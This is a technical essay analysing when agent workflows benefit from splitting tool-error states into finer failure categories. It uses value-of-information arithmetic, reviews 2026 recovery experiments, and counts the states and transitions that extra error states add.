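Suppose a workflow sends every tool error to one error state, although the errors belong to several subtypes. Three quantities matter:

- p(i), the share of errors that belong to subtype i
- s(i, a), the chance that action a fixes an error of subtype i
- q(j | i), the chance that the classifier gives label j to an error of subtype i

If the workflow responds to every error with the same action, its best expected success rate is

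V_shared = maxₐ Σᵢ p(i) s(i, a)

Perfect labels let it choose the best action for each subtype:

V_perfect = Σᵢ p(i) maxₐ s(i, a)

With imperfect labels, the workflow assigns an action a(j) to each label, and some errors get an action meant for another subtype:

V_labels = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) q(j | i) s(i, a(j))

V_perfect minus V_shared is the most that labels could add without new actions. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes it as the loss from having to decide before knowing the true state of the world.

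The example has two subtypes and two actions:

| Subtype | Share of errors | Retry succeeds | Repair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient error | 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Malformed argument | 40% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

(Repair sometimes fixes a transient error because it also sends the call again.)

Retrying every error succeeds at a rate of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, and repairing every error succeeds at a rate of 0.46, so if every error gets the same action, retrying is better. With perfect labels, the agent could choose the better action for each type of error, which would raise the rate to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76 and fix 26 more errors in every 100.

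If the classifier is right with probability q for both subtypes and the workflow always follows the label, expected success is 0.20 + 0.56q. Retrying everything gives 0.50, so splitting the category raises expected success once q exceeds about 0.54, which is only slightly better than chance.

That low threshold depends on the mix of errors. If 90% of errors were transient, retrying everything would succeed 72.5% of the time, and using perfect labels would succeed 79% of the time. The classifier would then need to be right about 87% of the time to match retrying everything, because most of its mistakes would be on transient errors that a plain retry would probably have fixed. For comparison, ATBench's human annotators matched the benchmark's failure modes 67.3% of the time, although they had 14 labels to choose from.

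### Ignoring a noisy label

In the original example, following a classifier that is right half the time gives a success rate of 0.48, slightly worse than having no labels. The workflow can avoid this loss by retrying regardless of the label. Using the same action for every label gives the shared-action result, so the best policy that is allowed to ignore the labels can never do worse than V_shared, before counting the cost of running the classifier.

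*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the general version for an agent that always chooses the best action given its observations. Iskandar considers a cautious rule that judges each policy by its worst expected result across a range of plausible probabilities, and shows that free information never has negative value under this rule if the decision-maker may ignore it. Without that option, the information can make the decision-maker worse off.

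A label can also be informative and still be worth nothing. In the example, retrying is the better action whenever the chance that an error is transient exceeds about 57%. Before any label, that chance is 60%. A "malformed argument" label from a classifier that is right 52% of the time lowers it to about 58%, so the workflow should still retry. This is a case of a result in De Lara and Gossner (2019), *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*: information has no value exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best after every possible signal. Here, any accuracy between about 46% and 54% is worthless. (Below 46%, the labels would help again if the workflow did the opposite of what they suggested.)

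To know when to ignore a label, a developer needs a reasonable estimate of the classifier's accuracy on real errors. Suppose 90% of errors are transient and the developer believes the classifier is 90% accurate, when it is really 70% accurate. Following the labels seems slightly better than always retrying, but its success rate is 0.64, compared with 0.725 for always retrying.

A classifier can also leave uncertain errors unlabelled, as Woo and colleagues' classifier did on ToolMaze's explicit errors. If its rates there (29.8% right, 3.9% wrong and the rest unlabelled) held for both subtypes in the example, and the workflow retried every unlabelled error, the workflow's success rate would be about 0.57. A classifier that labelled every error would need to be right about 65% of the time to match that. The comparison is rough, because a real classifier's rates would probably differ between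 the subtypes.

In theory, finer labels are never less useful than coarse ones if the workflow can recover the coarse label from the fine one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that observing two things is more informative than observing only one. PostgreSQL's error codes meet this condition because the first two characters always give the class. A model choosing among thirty narrow labels may not meet it, because a longer list can make the model worse at identifying the broad category. The same text notes that adding noise makes a signal less informative. Replacing a reliable coarse classifier with an unreliable fine one can therefore reduce the success rate, even if the workflow makes the best possible use of the new labels.

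### Subtypes with the same best action

Suppose the malformed arguments consist of missing fields and values of the wrong type. Missing fields make up 25% of all errors, and repair fixes them 85% of the time. Wrong types make up 15%, and repair fixes them 45% of the time. Repair still fixes 70% of malformed arguments overall, and it is still much better than retrying for both types of error.

Perfect labels for these two subtypes would not change the expected number of successes, because the workflow would repair the argument in both cases. A large difference in recovery rates is therefore not a reason to split a category, although a developer may be able to use it to see where a better action would help most.

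The answer changes if the developer adds an action that suits only one subtype. For example, if looking up the tool's schema before repairing a wrong type raised the repair's success rate from 0.45 to 0.75, the overall share of errors fixed would rise by 4.5 percentage points. But if the lookup didn't make repairs of missing fields less successful, the workflow could use it for every malformed argument and get the same gain without the split. The extra lookups might still take enough time to justify the split, but the higher success rate would not justify it.

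### A second attempt

With two attempts, a workflow without labels can retry first and repair the argument if the retry fails. Assume that the attempts are independent, so that for an error of a given subtype, a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one works:

| Policy | Transient errors fixed | Malformed arguments fixed | All errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry twice | 0.96 | 0.098 | 0.615 |
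| Repair twice | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.670 |
| Retry, then repair | 0.86 | 0.715 | 0.802 |
| Perfect labels, matching action twice | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.940 |

The gain from perfect labels falls from 0.26 to about 0.14. The failed retry already provides some of the information the classifier would, because 76% of the errors that remain after it are malformed arguments, compared with 40% at the start. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also found that choosing recovery actions by category helped most when the workflow was allowed only one attempt.

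Allowing a second attempt reduces the value of imperfect labels even more. With one attempt, using labels that are right 80% of the time would fix 148 more errors in every 1,000 than using no labels. With two, the best policy would be to repair twice when the label is "malformed argument" and otherwise retry and then repair, but this would fix only about 20 more than using no labels. Below about 73% accuracy, the labels wouldn't increase the number of errors fixed. Using them to try the likelier action first could still save time. At 80% accuracy, 35% of errors would need a second attempt, compared with 50% without labels.

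Assuming that attempts are independent raises the estimated gain from labels. A service that is still down after one retry may well be down for the next, and an agent that misunderstood an argument may repeat its mistake. In the extreme case where repeating an action always gives the same result, the best policy for both subtypes would be to try each action once. Perfect labels would then add nothing to the 0.802, although they could still reduce the number of attempts. The gain with two attempts could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.14, depending on how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated.

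One attempt can also make the next more likely to succeed. Duan and colleagues examined pairs of errors within the same run and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, but from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. These were separate errors, not two attempts at fixing one, but the result suggests that an agent can learn from an earlier recovery, an effect that a model with fixed success rates leaves out.

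### Costly mistakes

So far, every failed recovery has cost the same. A duplicate payment can be much worse than an unfinished task. To include this, let h(i, a) be the chance that an action causes the harm and L the cost of that harm, measured in successful recoveries. The value of an action is then

s(i, a) − L × h(i, a)

Suppose that 1% of errors are payments that timed out. Retrying leaves the bill paid in 90% of these cases but charges the customer twice in 30%. Asking a person gets the bill paid in 70% and never causes a duplicate. Retrying gets more bills paid, but asking is better if the harm of a duplicate is more than two thirds of the benefit of a successful recovery. If a duplicate is as bad as losing 50 recoveries, handling these payments separately is worth 148 recoveries per 1,000 errors. That happens to equal the benefit of the 80% accurate classifier with one attempt, even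 though these payments are only 1% of errors.

The chance of a duplicate can be substantial. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), agents received a server error after a write, with the same message whether or not the write had taken effect. Averaged over 16 models, agents mishandled the error in 49.7% of runs, either by repeating a write that had already worked or by failing to repeat one that hadn't. About 41% of the mishandled runs, or roughly one in five of all runs, produced a duplicate effect. In about half of the mishandled runs, the application refused the repeated write, so the damage depended partly on the service.

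A more precise diagnosis may be impossible in these cases. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a write that times out and a check that then finds nothing. Three different causes fit this evidence:

| Action | The write never ran | The write is still running | The write ran, but the check can't see it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original idempotency key | One effect | One effect | One effect |
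| Retry with a different key | One effect | Two effects | Two effects |
| Wait, or leave it unresolved | No effect | One effect | One effect |

Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence shows that the original call has had no effect and won't have one later. A workflow can't tell which of the three causes produced these timeouts, but it can tell whether the call was a write and whether it carried a key. Those two facts are enough to choose a safe response, so they are a better basis for a separate category than the causes are.

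Li's results support dividing writes in this way. When a write returned an error but had taken effect, or was going to, the strongest models duplicated it in 1.5% of episodes if the service accepted idempotency keys. They duplicated it far more often when they could only check for the write. If keys cut the chance of a duplicate in the payment example from 30% to 1.5%, the benefit of asking a person would fall from 148 recoveries per 1,000 errors to about 6. Adding support for keys to the tool could therefore remove most of the need for a separate error state.

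When a mistake is this harmful, a category can also be useful despite many false alarms. Suppose that asking a person about an ordinary error is worse than retrying by a tenth of the value of a recovery. If a duplicate payment is as bad as losing 50 recoveries and there are no keys, asking would be worthwhile even if only one in 100 errors in the category were really a timed-out payment. In practice, the tool's name would usually identify payments far more accurately.

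Success rates estimated from logs can make retrying look safer than it is, because an unprotected retry may succeed only because the original write never ran. In one test, Liu and colleagues replayed each of 40 decisions under all three causes, and 41 of the 120 replays ended with exactly one effect and a finished recovery. Eleven of those 41 came from such retries, which would have caused duplicates under the other two causes.

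### Conditions for a split

A split has to recover enough extra tasks, or prevent enough harm, to pay for its upkeep. If a workflow handles N errors over some period, the split is worth having when

N × (V_labels − V_shared) > U

where V includes any harm and U is the cost of the split over the same period, in the same units. That cost includes running the classifier and maintaining its rules, the recovery actions and the transitions for each added state.

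Splitting a failure category can help only if at least two subtypes need different actions. The Model Context Protocol's old categories for invalid arguments and invalid input data didn't need different actions. The workflow must also have a signal that separates the subtypes well enough to change its choice of action. PostgreSQL's separate error codes for a missing table and a missing permission provide such a signal, but a timeout alone doesn't.

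The subtype must also be common or harmful enough to justify a separate response. Every run in which Pysklo and colleagues recorded an endpoint error failed, but these errors were so rare when agents had documentation that rescuing every affected run would raise the overall pass rate by at most half a percentage point. A timed-out payment may be just as rare, but the need to prevent a duplicate payment can justify handling it separately.

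A split can take more time to maintain than it saves. Suppose a workflow has 1,000 errors a month in the original 60–40 mix, each unresolved error takes a person ten minutes to fix, and the split takes four hours a month to maintain. With one attempt per error, the classifier that is right 80% of the time would save almost 25 hours a month. With two attempts, it would save a little over three hours, which is less than the upkeep, so a single error state that retries and then repairs would be better.

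The developer may know only that the classifier's accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Iskandar recommends calculating the value of information across the whole plausible range and comparing it with the decision threshold. With one attempt, the split would save between 6 and 25 hours, which is always more than the upkeep. With two attempts, it would save between zero and just over three hours, which is always less. The developer would not need a more precise estimate of accuracy in either case. If the upkeep were ten hours, however, the decision with one attempt would depend on the true accuracy, and it would make sense to test the classifier on a sample of real errors before adding the new states.

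## Experiments on whether better diagnosis improves recovery

The break-even calculation used invented success rates, but several groups ran experiments in 2026 that provide evidence on whether real agents recover more often when the workflow identifies the type of failure. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because the diagnosis selected the recovery action in some experiments and only added text for the model to read in others.

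### A different action for each class of failure

Suresh Babu and Agrawal ran the most direct test. Their "self-healing orchestrator" is a program that monitors an agent's steps, sorts each failure into one of eight classes and looks up what to do:

| Failure class | Main recovery actions |
|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | Retry after a pause, use an equivalent tool, or replan |
| Bad arguments | Repair or regenerate the call |
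| Malformed or incomplete output | Request corrected output or use another tool |
| Wrong tool | Replan the step and choose another tool |
| Stale or missing context | Retrieve the information again |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source |
| Answer rejected by a check | Find supporting evidence and regenerate the answer |
| Loop without progress | Stop the loop and replan, or escalate |

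They tested it on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools, such as an order lookup and a shipping calculator. In the main experiment, a fixed program carried out each task, with no language model involved, and the simulator injected faults at rates from zero to a high-stress level. The seven fault types were timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed output, partial responses, changed schemas, stale context and contradictory evidence. By the definitions in the table, these fall into only five of the eight classes.

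| Method | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 2.24 |
| ReAct-style loop | 94.1% | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 3.63 |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 3.25 |

Self-healing completed 28.7 percentage points more tasks than the version with no recovery, but plain retrying accounts for 24.4 of those points. Adding diagnosis cut the share of failed tasks from 5.5% with retrying alone to 1.2%.

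The advantage over retrying also depended on the fault. It was 11 points for unavailable tools and 16 for timeouts, where retrying is already a sensible response. For malformed output, partial responses, changed schemas and stale context, it was between 27 and 31 points. This is roughly the pattern to expect if matching the action to the failure helped, although the 14-point advantage for contradictory evidence doesn't fit it very well.

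In a separate test at two fault rates, each method had the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Self-healing with one attempt did about as well as retrying with two, so diagnosis helped about as much as one extra attempt when few were allowed. With five attempts, diagnosis made almost no difference.

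Retrying may look better here than it would in practice. The random seed for each fault depends on the attempt number, so each retry draws the fault again and it often disappears. Retrying alone succeeded in 73.1% of the runs with stale context, although a real source would often return the same stale page again. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tested agents that operate desktop software, most agents recovered less often as the limit on recovery steps rose. If real faults are more persistent than the simulated ones, extra attempts would replace diagnosis less well than they do in the table.

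### Problems with the simulation

A fair comparison gives every method the same faults. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say the faults were matched across methods, but they also list the method as an input to the random seed, which would give each method different faults.

The results suggest that the versions faced different faults. The published "recovery" rates appear to be the share of all runs that succeeded after a recovery. Subtracting them from the success rates gives the share that succeeded without a recovery, which was 70.1% for the version with no recovery and 72.8% for full replanning. These two numbers should be equal if the faults were matched. Another test used plausible wrong results that raised no error. The five versions without a verifier recovered from none of them, yet their failure rates ranged from 13.2% to 17.6%.

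This mismatch is too small to explain the main result. Self-healing succeeded in about 96% of the runs that needed recovery, compared with 81% for retrying and 77% for full replanning.

The ablation appears to be properly matched, since 67.0% of runs succeeded without a recovery in every version. Removing the classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, or by about 54 runs in 1,500. Removing the targeted recovery actions also gave 95.7%, with the same number of recovery steps, calls and logged events, so the two versions probably behaved identically. Labels and matching actions only work together, so the ablation makes only one comparison. It shows the combined value of the classifier and the targeted actions, but can't separate the value of a correct label from the value of a well-chosen action.

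(The classifier itself was cheap. Removing the verifier cut the calls per task from 3.30 to 2.30 without lowering success, so most of the extra cost over plain retrying came from checking results.)

A more serious concern is that Suresh Babu and Agrawal designed the faults, the classes and the recovery actions themselves, which they acknowledge could have favoured their method. Self-healing recovered from every case of stale context and contradictory evidence, probably because the actions fit the simulated faults so closely. They also don't report how often the classifier was right. Its task was much easier than labelling ATBench's failure modes, which models mostly got wrong, because the simulation used only a handful of fault templates.

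The verifier had a similar advantage because it used the benchmark's own success criteria, which are close to an answer key. When results were plausible but wrong, self-healing completed every task with the verifier and 82.4% of them without it, slightly fewer than the methods that made no diagnosis.

A smaller test had a live model choose tools, write arguments and compose the answer. Retrying, full replanning and self-healing each completed all 30 runs. Self-healing and full replanning each recovered from a fault in 14 runs, while retrying did so in only 6, so the model could evidently often find the answer despite an unrecovered step. Full replanning makes no diagnosis, so its tie with self-healing provides no evidence that the failure classes helped. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

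### More detail in a correct diagnosis

If a person supplies the diagnosis, a classifier's mistakes can't affect the results. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used human diagnoses of 270 real failed runs, 163 from simulated household robots and 107 from agents operating desktop software. Two annotators worked out what had gone wrong in each run and agreed on one diagnosis.

In one run, an agent filling in an expenses claim misread a grade B on the worksheet as an A at step 26. It then applied a 100% allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83. A coarse diagnosis gives the location of the failure, step 26, and its category, which combines one of six stages (here "representation") with one of nine mechanisms (here "misinterpretation"). The detailed diagnosis adds the evidence, including the worksheet, and the chain of later errors.

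Five models then resumed each task from just before the mistake, once with the coarse diagnosis and once with the detailed one:

| Failed runs | Coarse diagnosis | Detailed diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 30.89% | 31.93% | +1.04 |
| 145 where the diagnosis needs visual evidence | 32.83% | 35.31% | +2.48 |
| 125 where text is enough | 28.64% | 28.00% | −0.64 |

The overall difference is 14 recoveries in 1,350 pairs of attempts, which could easily be chance. The result for visual failures is more suggestive, with 18 extra recoveries in 725 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because every model was tested on the same 145 runs. The gain also varied by model. On these runs, GPT-5.6 Luna improved by 5.52 percentage points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.69 and Qwen3.5-27B not at all.

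Most of the benefit seems to have come from the evidence. On the visual failures, adding only the evidence raised recovery by 2.62 points, and adding only the chain of errors raised it by 1.24 points. Once the agent had the evidence, adding the chain lowered recovery by 0.14 points. This makes sense because the evidence does more than describe the mistake. For a misread worksheet, it includes the correct grade.

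*Fine-MFA* therefore tests how much detail a diagnosis should contain, not how many categories a workflow should have, since both versions used the same stages and mechanisms. Every version included the category, so the results don't show how much the category contributed.

About two thirds of attempts failed even though the agents had a correct diagnosis and started just before the error. The feedback could also include evidence from later in the failed run, which no agent would have at that point. In one task, a robot had to move a plum but had picked up a plate. The diagnosis identified this mistake, but GPT-5.6 Luna moved the plate again. In another, Qwen3.5-27B corrected its error and found the can it needed, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

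Agents that had to write their own diagnoses would presumably do worse. Zhao and colleagues tested five models on the same 270 runs, with and without tools for searching the records. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with one set of tools, chose the right mechanism in 33.3% of runs, the right stage in 53.0% and both in 22.6%. A model judge gave GPT-5.6 Sol's claimed links between errors an average of 84.9 out of 100 for being supported by the record, but the links scored only 2.9 out of 100 for matching the annotators' account. Newer models may do better, but a workflow that used labels like these to choose recovery actions would often choose the wrong one.

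### Labels, error messages and valid alternatives

Experiments on feedback help explain why extra detail sometimes makes a large difference and sometimes none. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models play 50 text-based games. Each game had three rooms and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with a limit of four model calls per game.

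| Feedback after a failure | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Label, location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same facts plus the label, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

The label and the location made almost no difference, while the list of up to 12 valid commands more than doubled the number of wins. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included taking a spork from the chest, and the model won by doing that in its next plan. Writing the same facts as prose worked about as well as putting them in named fields.

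This is a weak test of failure categories because every invalid command got the same label. The list of valid commands also does more than diagnose the failure. In a game that takes two steps to win, it may come close to giving away the answer. Many real tools can't produce such a list, but some can. For example, a database can list its tables, which is what an agent needs when it has invented a table name.

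Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of this information. On a subset of 15 games with the original error message, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2, whether they had four, six or eight calls. With the full feedback, Qwen won 11 games with four calls and 12 with eight, while Llama won 9 and 11. An invalid command stays invalid however often the model repeats it, unlike a simulated fault that disappears on the next draw.

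Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, found that detailed feedback improved recovery very little. Their agents translated questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. In one version, when the database rejected a query, the workflow compared the query with the database schema, and a model wrote a hint for fixing it. The other version passed on the database's own error message. Both versions detected failures the same way and allowed the same number of corrections.

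Across six models and 1,917 failed queries, 20.9% of the corrected results matched the reference answer exactly with the detailed hints and 19.9% with the raw errors. That small advantage is doubtful. The correct result was empty for 230 of the queries, and any non-empty output for these received full marks on the benchmark's text-overlap score. Without those queries, the text-overlap score was slightly higher with the raw errors (0.365) than with the detailed hints (0.350).

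The two studies seem to conflict, but a difference in what the models already knew could explain their results. In the games, the list of valid commands was new information. In the database workflow, the model that corrected the query had the schema, with its valid names, in its prompt whichever feedback it received, so a hint based on the schema mostly repeated the prompt. Feedback probably helps when it supplies a fact the agent lacks, which a more precise description of the failure may not do.

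Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from detecting a failure and sending the query back, and that the quality of the feedback matters little. Their evidence only partly supports this. They didn't test a retry with no feedback, so the plain error message could still have been important. A closer comparison on 214 queries ruled out an F1 advantage of more than 0.075 for the detailed hints, but that is a wide margin when both versions scored about 0.2. Their headline recovery rate of 91.7% counts any query that eventually returned something, and most of those results did not match the reference answer exactly.

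Tomczak's *CYGNET* (2026) reports a similar result on another Cypher benchmark. A plain wording of the database error worked nearly as well as the most detailed feedback organised by error category, and used far fewer tokens.

The raw-error version still made one coarse distinction, between queries the database rejected and queries that ran but were too strict to return anything. In the second case, the model received a fixed list of six suggestions, such as ignoring capitalization. Making this distinction required no classifier.

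Recovery rates differed a lot between finer error types. The workflow recovered 88% of the 75 queries that broke the schema and 49% of the 119 with runtime errors, but none of the 31 with pure syntax errors. A separate category for syntax errors might still be useful if another action, such as switching to a stronger model, could fix them, but Prokopiou and colleagues didn't try one.

### Repairing the right step

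Some apparent recoveries are luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful multi-agent runs three times each with the same settings, and the agents failed in 85 of the 162 repeats. A failed task can also pass by chance when repeated, so a single pass after a failure is weak evidence that anything fixed the original problem.

One question was how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the agents never obtained the weather records. In a full rerun, they didn't obtain the records either, but they gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns.

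To limit this effect, Luan and colleagues built a system that replays the recorded run up to a chosen step and lets the agents continue from there. Their repair method checks each step for signs of their four failure categories, using fixed rules and a model acting as judge. When a step looks suspicious enough, the system replays the run to that point and adds an instruction that depends on the category. For repeated or stalled progress, for instance, it asks for an action that moves the task forward. They compared this with other ways of repairing the same 536 failures:

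| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice for its category | 1 | 20.15% |
| Rerun the whole task | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

One well-placed intervention repaired almost three times as many failures as up to three complete reruns. General feedback, through reflection or criticism, did worse than starting again.

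This is good evidence for targeted repair, but not necessarily for the four categories. The interventions at random and final steps included no advice, so the comparison changes both where the repair happens and what it contains, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment did not test a general instruction, such as asking the agents to reconsider, at the same suspicious step. If that repaired close to 20% of failures, the benefit would come from finding the step, and a single error state with a good detector could provide it.

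Intervening can also do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compared paired runs with and without a refresh of what the agent had observed, and found that the refresh made some tasks succeed and others fail. A policy that chose whether to refresh, which is about the coarsest diagnosis possible, raised success by 3.00 percentage points, or nine of 300 episodes. The gain was largest when the observations were badly out of date.

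### Help that suits the task

In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the help doesn't suit the problem. They looked at failures on practice tasks, decided on the main weakness for each kind of task, and chose a recovery policy before the test. For household chores in a text-based simulator, the problem was invalid actions, so they added a filter that ranked the available actions. For tasks involving several apps, agents didn't know the procedures, so the policy supplied instructions. For extracting figures from financial reports, the problem was strict formatting, so the policy supplied worked examples.

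| Tasks | Matching help | General help | Mismatched help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 91.94% | 52.24% | 52.24% |
| Several apps | 70.24% | 61.90% | 64.88% |
| Financial reports | 94.50% | 80.50% | 37.75% |

Matching help did best each time, and mismatched help did very badly on the financial reports. The evidence from the app tasks is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap and mismatched help did slightly better than general help. General help also differs from matching help in more than its target. Its scores on the chores and the financial reports are the same as those of ACE, a separate method that builds a broad set of instructions from experience.

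Wang and colleagues made one diagnosis for each kind of task and applied it throughout, so these results don't show that a workflow should diagnose each failure as it happens. Their approach is closer to writing a better error state for a particular job than to adding several error states.

They also tested giving the agent only the diagnosis label. On 134 household tasks, the agent completed 39.55% with no help and 38.81% with the label alone, a difference of one task. With the ranked actions, it completed 90.30%. Neither part of the recovery policy helped much by itself. The recovery instructions lowered success by 0.75 points when the agent could choose from every action, and the ranking without the instructions raised it by 3.73 points. Together they raised it by 49.26 points.

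The diagnosis also wasn't always necessary for finding a good policy. On the household tasks, Wang and colleagues had another version search the full library of recovery actions without a diagnosis, and it was just as accurate. The diagnosis only left far fewer policies to search. Trying actions in turn made up for the missing diagnosis, much as in the worked calculation with two attempts. But the workflow moved on to the next action only when the benchmark's verifier reported that the last one had failed. A real agent often has no such signal, and some actions can't be tried in turn because they have lasting effects.

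### Varying only the number of categories

None of these studies varies only the number of failure categories. The orchestrator's ablation compares eight classes with none, but it also removes the matching recovery actions. Woo and colleagues found that, on ToolMaze, the program told the exact fault did better than the one that had to classify it, but the two programs also placed their advice differently.

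A researcher could conveniently run the missing experiment on the orchestrator by merging its eight classes into four, then two, while keeping the faults, budget and set of recovery actions the same. Each merged class would use whichever action or sequence of actions worked best for it on separate practice runs. If the orchestrator still completed about 99.3% of tasks with four classes, the finer division would add nothing in that setting.

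The classifier would also need to make realistic mistakes, because a nearly perfect one would hide the main drawback of fine categories. One option is to run the test twice, first with the true class of every fault and then with labels from a model that is given only the error message and the recent steps. The first run would measure how much the extra categories could help, and the second would measure how much of that benefit remains when a model has to assign them.

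## How added error states enlarge the workflow

An experiment that varied only the number of failure categories would measure the benefit of using finer categories. Designers can estimate much of the added complexity without an experiment, by counting the states, transitions and tests that each new category adds. Some of these counts grow much faster than the number of categories.

### Counting states and transitions

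Suppose a workflow has n working states, one for each step, and k failure categories. If all the steps share one error state per category, the workflow gains k states. Each step may need a transition into every error state and another back to the step that failed, so there may be up to nk transitions in each direction. If each step instead has its own error state for each category, the workflow gains nk states, with the same maximum number of transitions.

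Recovery can also fail. A repaired call may time out, which takes the workflow from one error state to another, or it may fail again for the same reason, which keeps the workflow where it is. If any category can follow any other, shared error states need k² transitions of this sort and separate ones need nk². For a workflow with five steps, the totals are:

| | Shared, k = 1 | Shared, k = 4 | Separate, k = 1 | Separate, k = 4 |
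|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error states | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Entries from working states | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Returns to working states | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Transitions after a failed recovery | 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| All error transitions | 11 | 56 | 15 | 120 |

With shared error states, going from one failure category to four increases the workflow from six states to nine, but the number of error transitions increases fivefold.

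These are upper limits because not every error can occur at every step, and several errors may lead back to the same state. A payment timeout, for example, can occur only at a step that sends a payment. In StateFlow's database workflow, the Error state leads only to Solve or Verify, wherever the error happened.

When steps share an error state, the workflow also has to record which step failed. A simple state machine stores only its current state, so once it enters a shared timeout state, it has no record of which step to return to. The workflow can store the step in, for example, a variable or the history of the run, which StateFlow's transition function can read. Separate error states make this extra record unnecessary because each state identifies its step.

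### Retry counters

Most error states allow a limited number of attempts, so the workflow has to count them. If it allows two retries for each of four categories, each counter has three values (zero, one or two retries used), and together the counters have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A simple state machine would have to include these counts in its current state, so each of the nine states would need 81 versions, for a total of 729. Harel's *Statecharts* (1987) gives a larger example, in which two independent components with a thousand states each produce a million states when a designer combines them in one flat diagram.

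In practice, a developer would store the retry counts as variables. The diagram keeps its nine states, and each retry has a guard, a condition for taking a transition, such as "fewer than two retries used". The developer can then raise the limit from two to ten by changing one number.

Variables such as a timeout counter shorten the diagram without reducing what the workflow can do. Suppose a call times out twice, then fails because of a malformed argument, and the repaired call times out again. The workflow should either retry or stop, depending on whether the repair reset the timeout counter. The diagram is the same either way, so a tester has to run this sequence to find out.

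If the counters are independent, a tester can check each one at each of its three values, which takes 12 cases instead of 81. A limit on total retries makes the counters depend on each other, but it also rules out most combinations. With at most two retries across all four categories, only 15 of the 81 remain.

Counting errors separately for each step makes the number of states grow much faster. Five steps and four categories need 20 counters, which have about 3.5 billion combinations if each counter has three possible values. Clearing a step's counters when it succeeds reduces this to 81 for the current step, but the program must detect success correctly, because a failing step may never reach its limit if its counters are cleared too early.

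### One transition in place of many

Statecharts represent large state machines compactly. In a statechart, one state can enclose several others, and a transition that leaves the enclosing state applies to every state inside it. Harel, who developed statecharts, gives the example of an aircraft in which pulling a yellow handle ejects the seat in all airborne states. An ordinary diagram would need a separate arrow from each of those states. A statechart can also have a history entrance, which returns the system to whichever inner state it was in last.

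To draw the five-step workflow this way, a developer could put the steps inside a state called Working, the four shared error states inside one called Recovering, and both inside an outer state. Four transitions from the outer state, one for each category, would replace the 20 entries and the 16 transitions after failed recoveries. One transition from Recovering to Working's history entrance would replace the 20 returns. The diagram would need five error arrows instead of 56, and adding a sixth step would not add any error arrows.

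The EXCEPTION state in *MarkovSim*, which can interrupt any other state, works in much the same way.

A general transition can apply to steps where it shouldn't. Returning to the last step after a timeout is fine for a search but could repeat a payment. Giving the payment step its own timeout transition would create two transitions for the same event, which is a contradiction in Harel's original notation. In UML, a later standard for software diagrams, the inner state's transition takes precedence, so the payment step can override the general rule. In both notations, someone has to realise that payments need an exception, which is easier to overlook when a single arrow covers every step.

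The history entrance can also lead to the wrong step. If recovery rolls back two steps, the workflow should resume at the earlier step, but the history entrance returns it to the one that failed. Harel's notation includes an action that clears the history. In the paper's main example, a digital watch, this action erases the record of the last display when the battery dies.

### Instructions, limits and loops

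Even if the diagram has few arrows, the developer also has to write instructions for each error state, choose which tools the model may use there and decide when recovery should stop. In *MarkovSim*'s REFINEMENT state, for example, an engineer gets a request for help after a fixed number of failed attempts and can allow more attempts, end the run or discuss the problem.

A limit on attempts can still allow a very long wait. CloudCruise, a service that automates work in web browsers, can put a run back in the queue when a website is temporarily unavailable. The first wait is about ten minutes, and each later wait is twice as long as the one before. Customers can allow up to ten attempts, and the waits would then total about a week.

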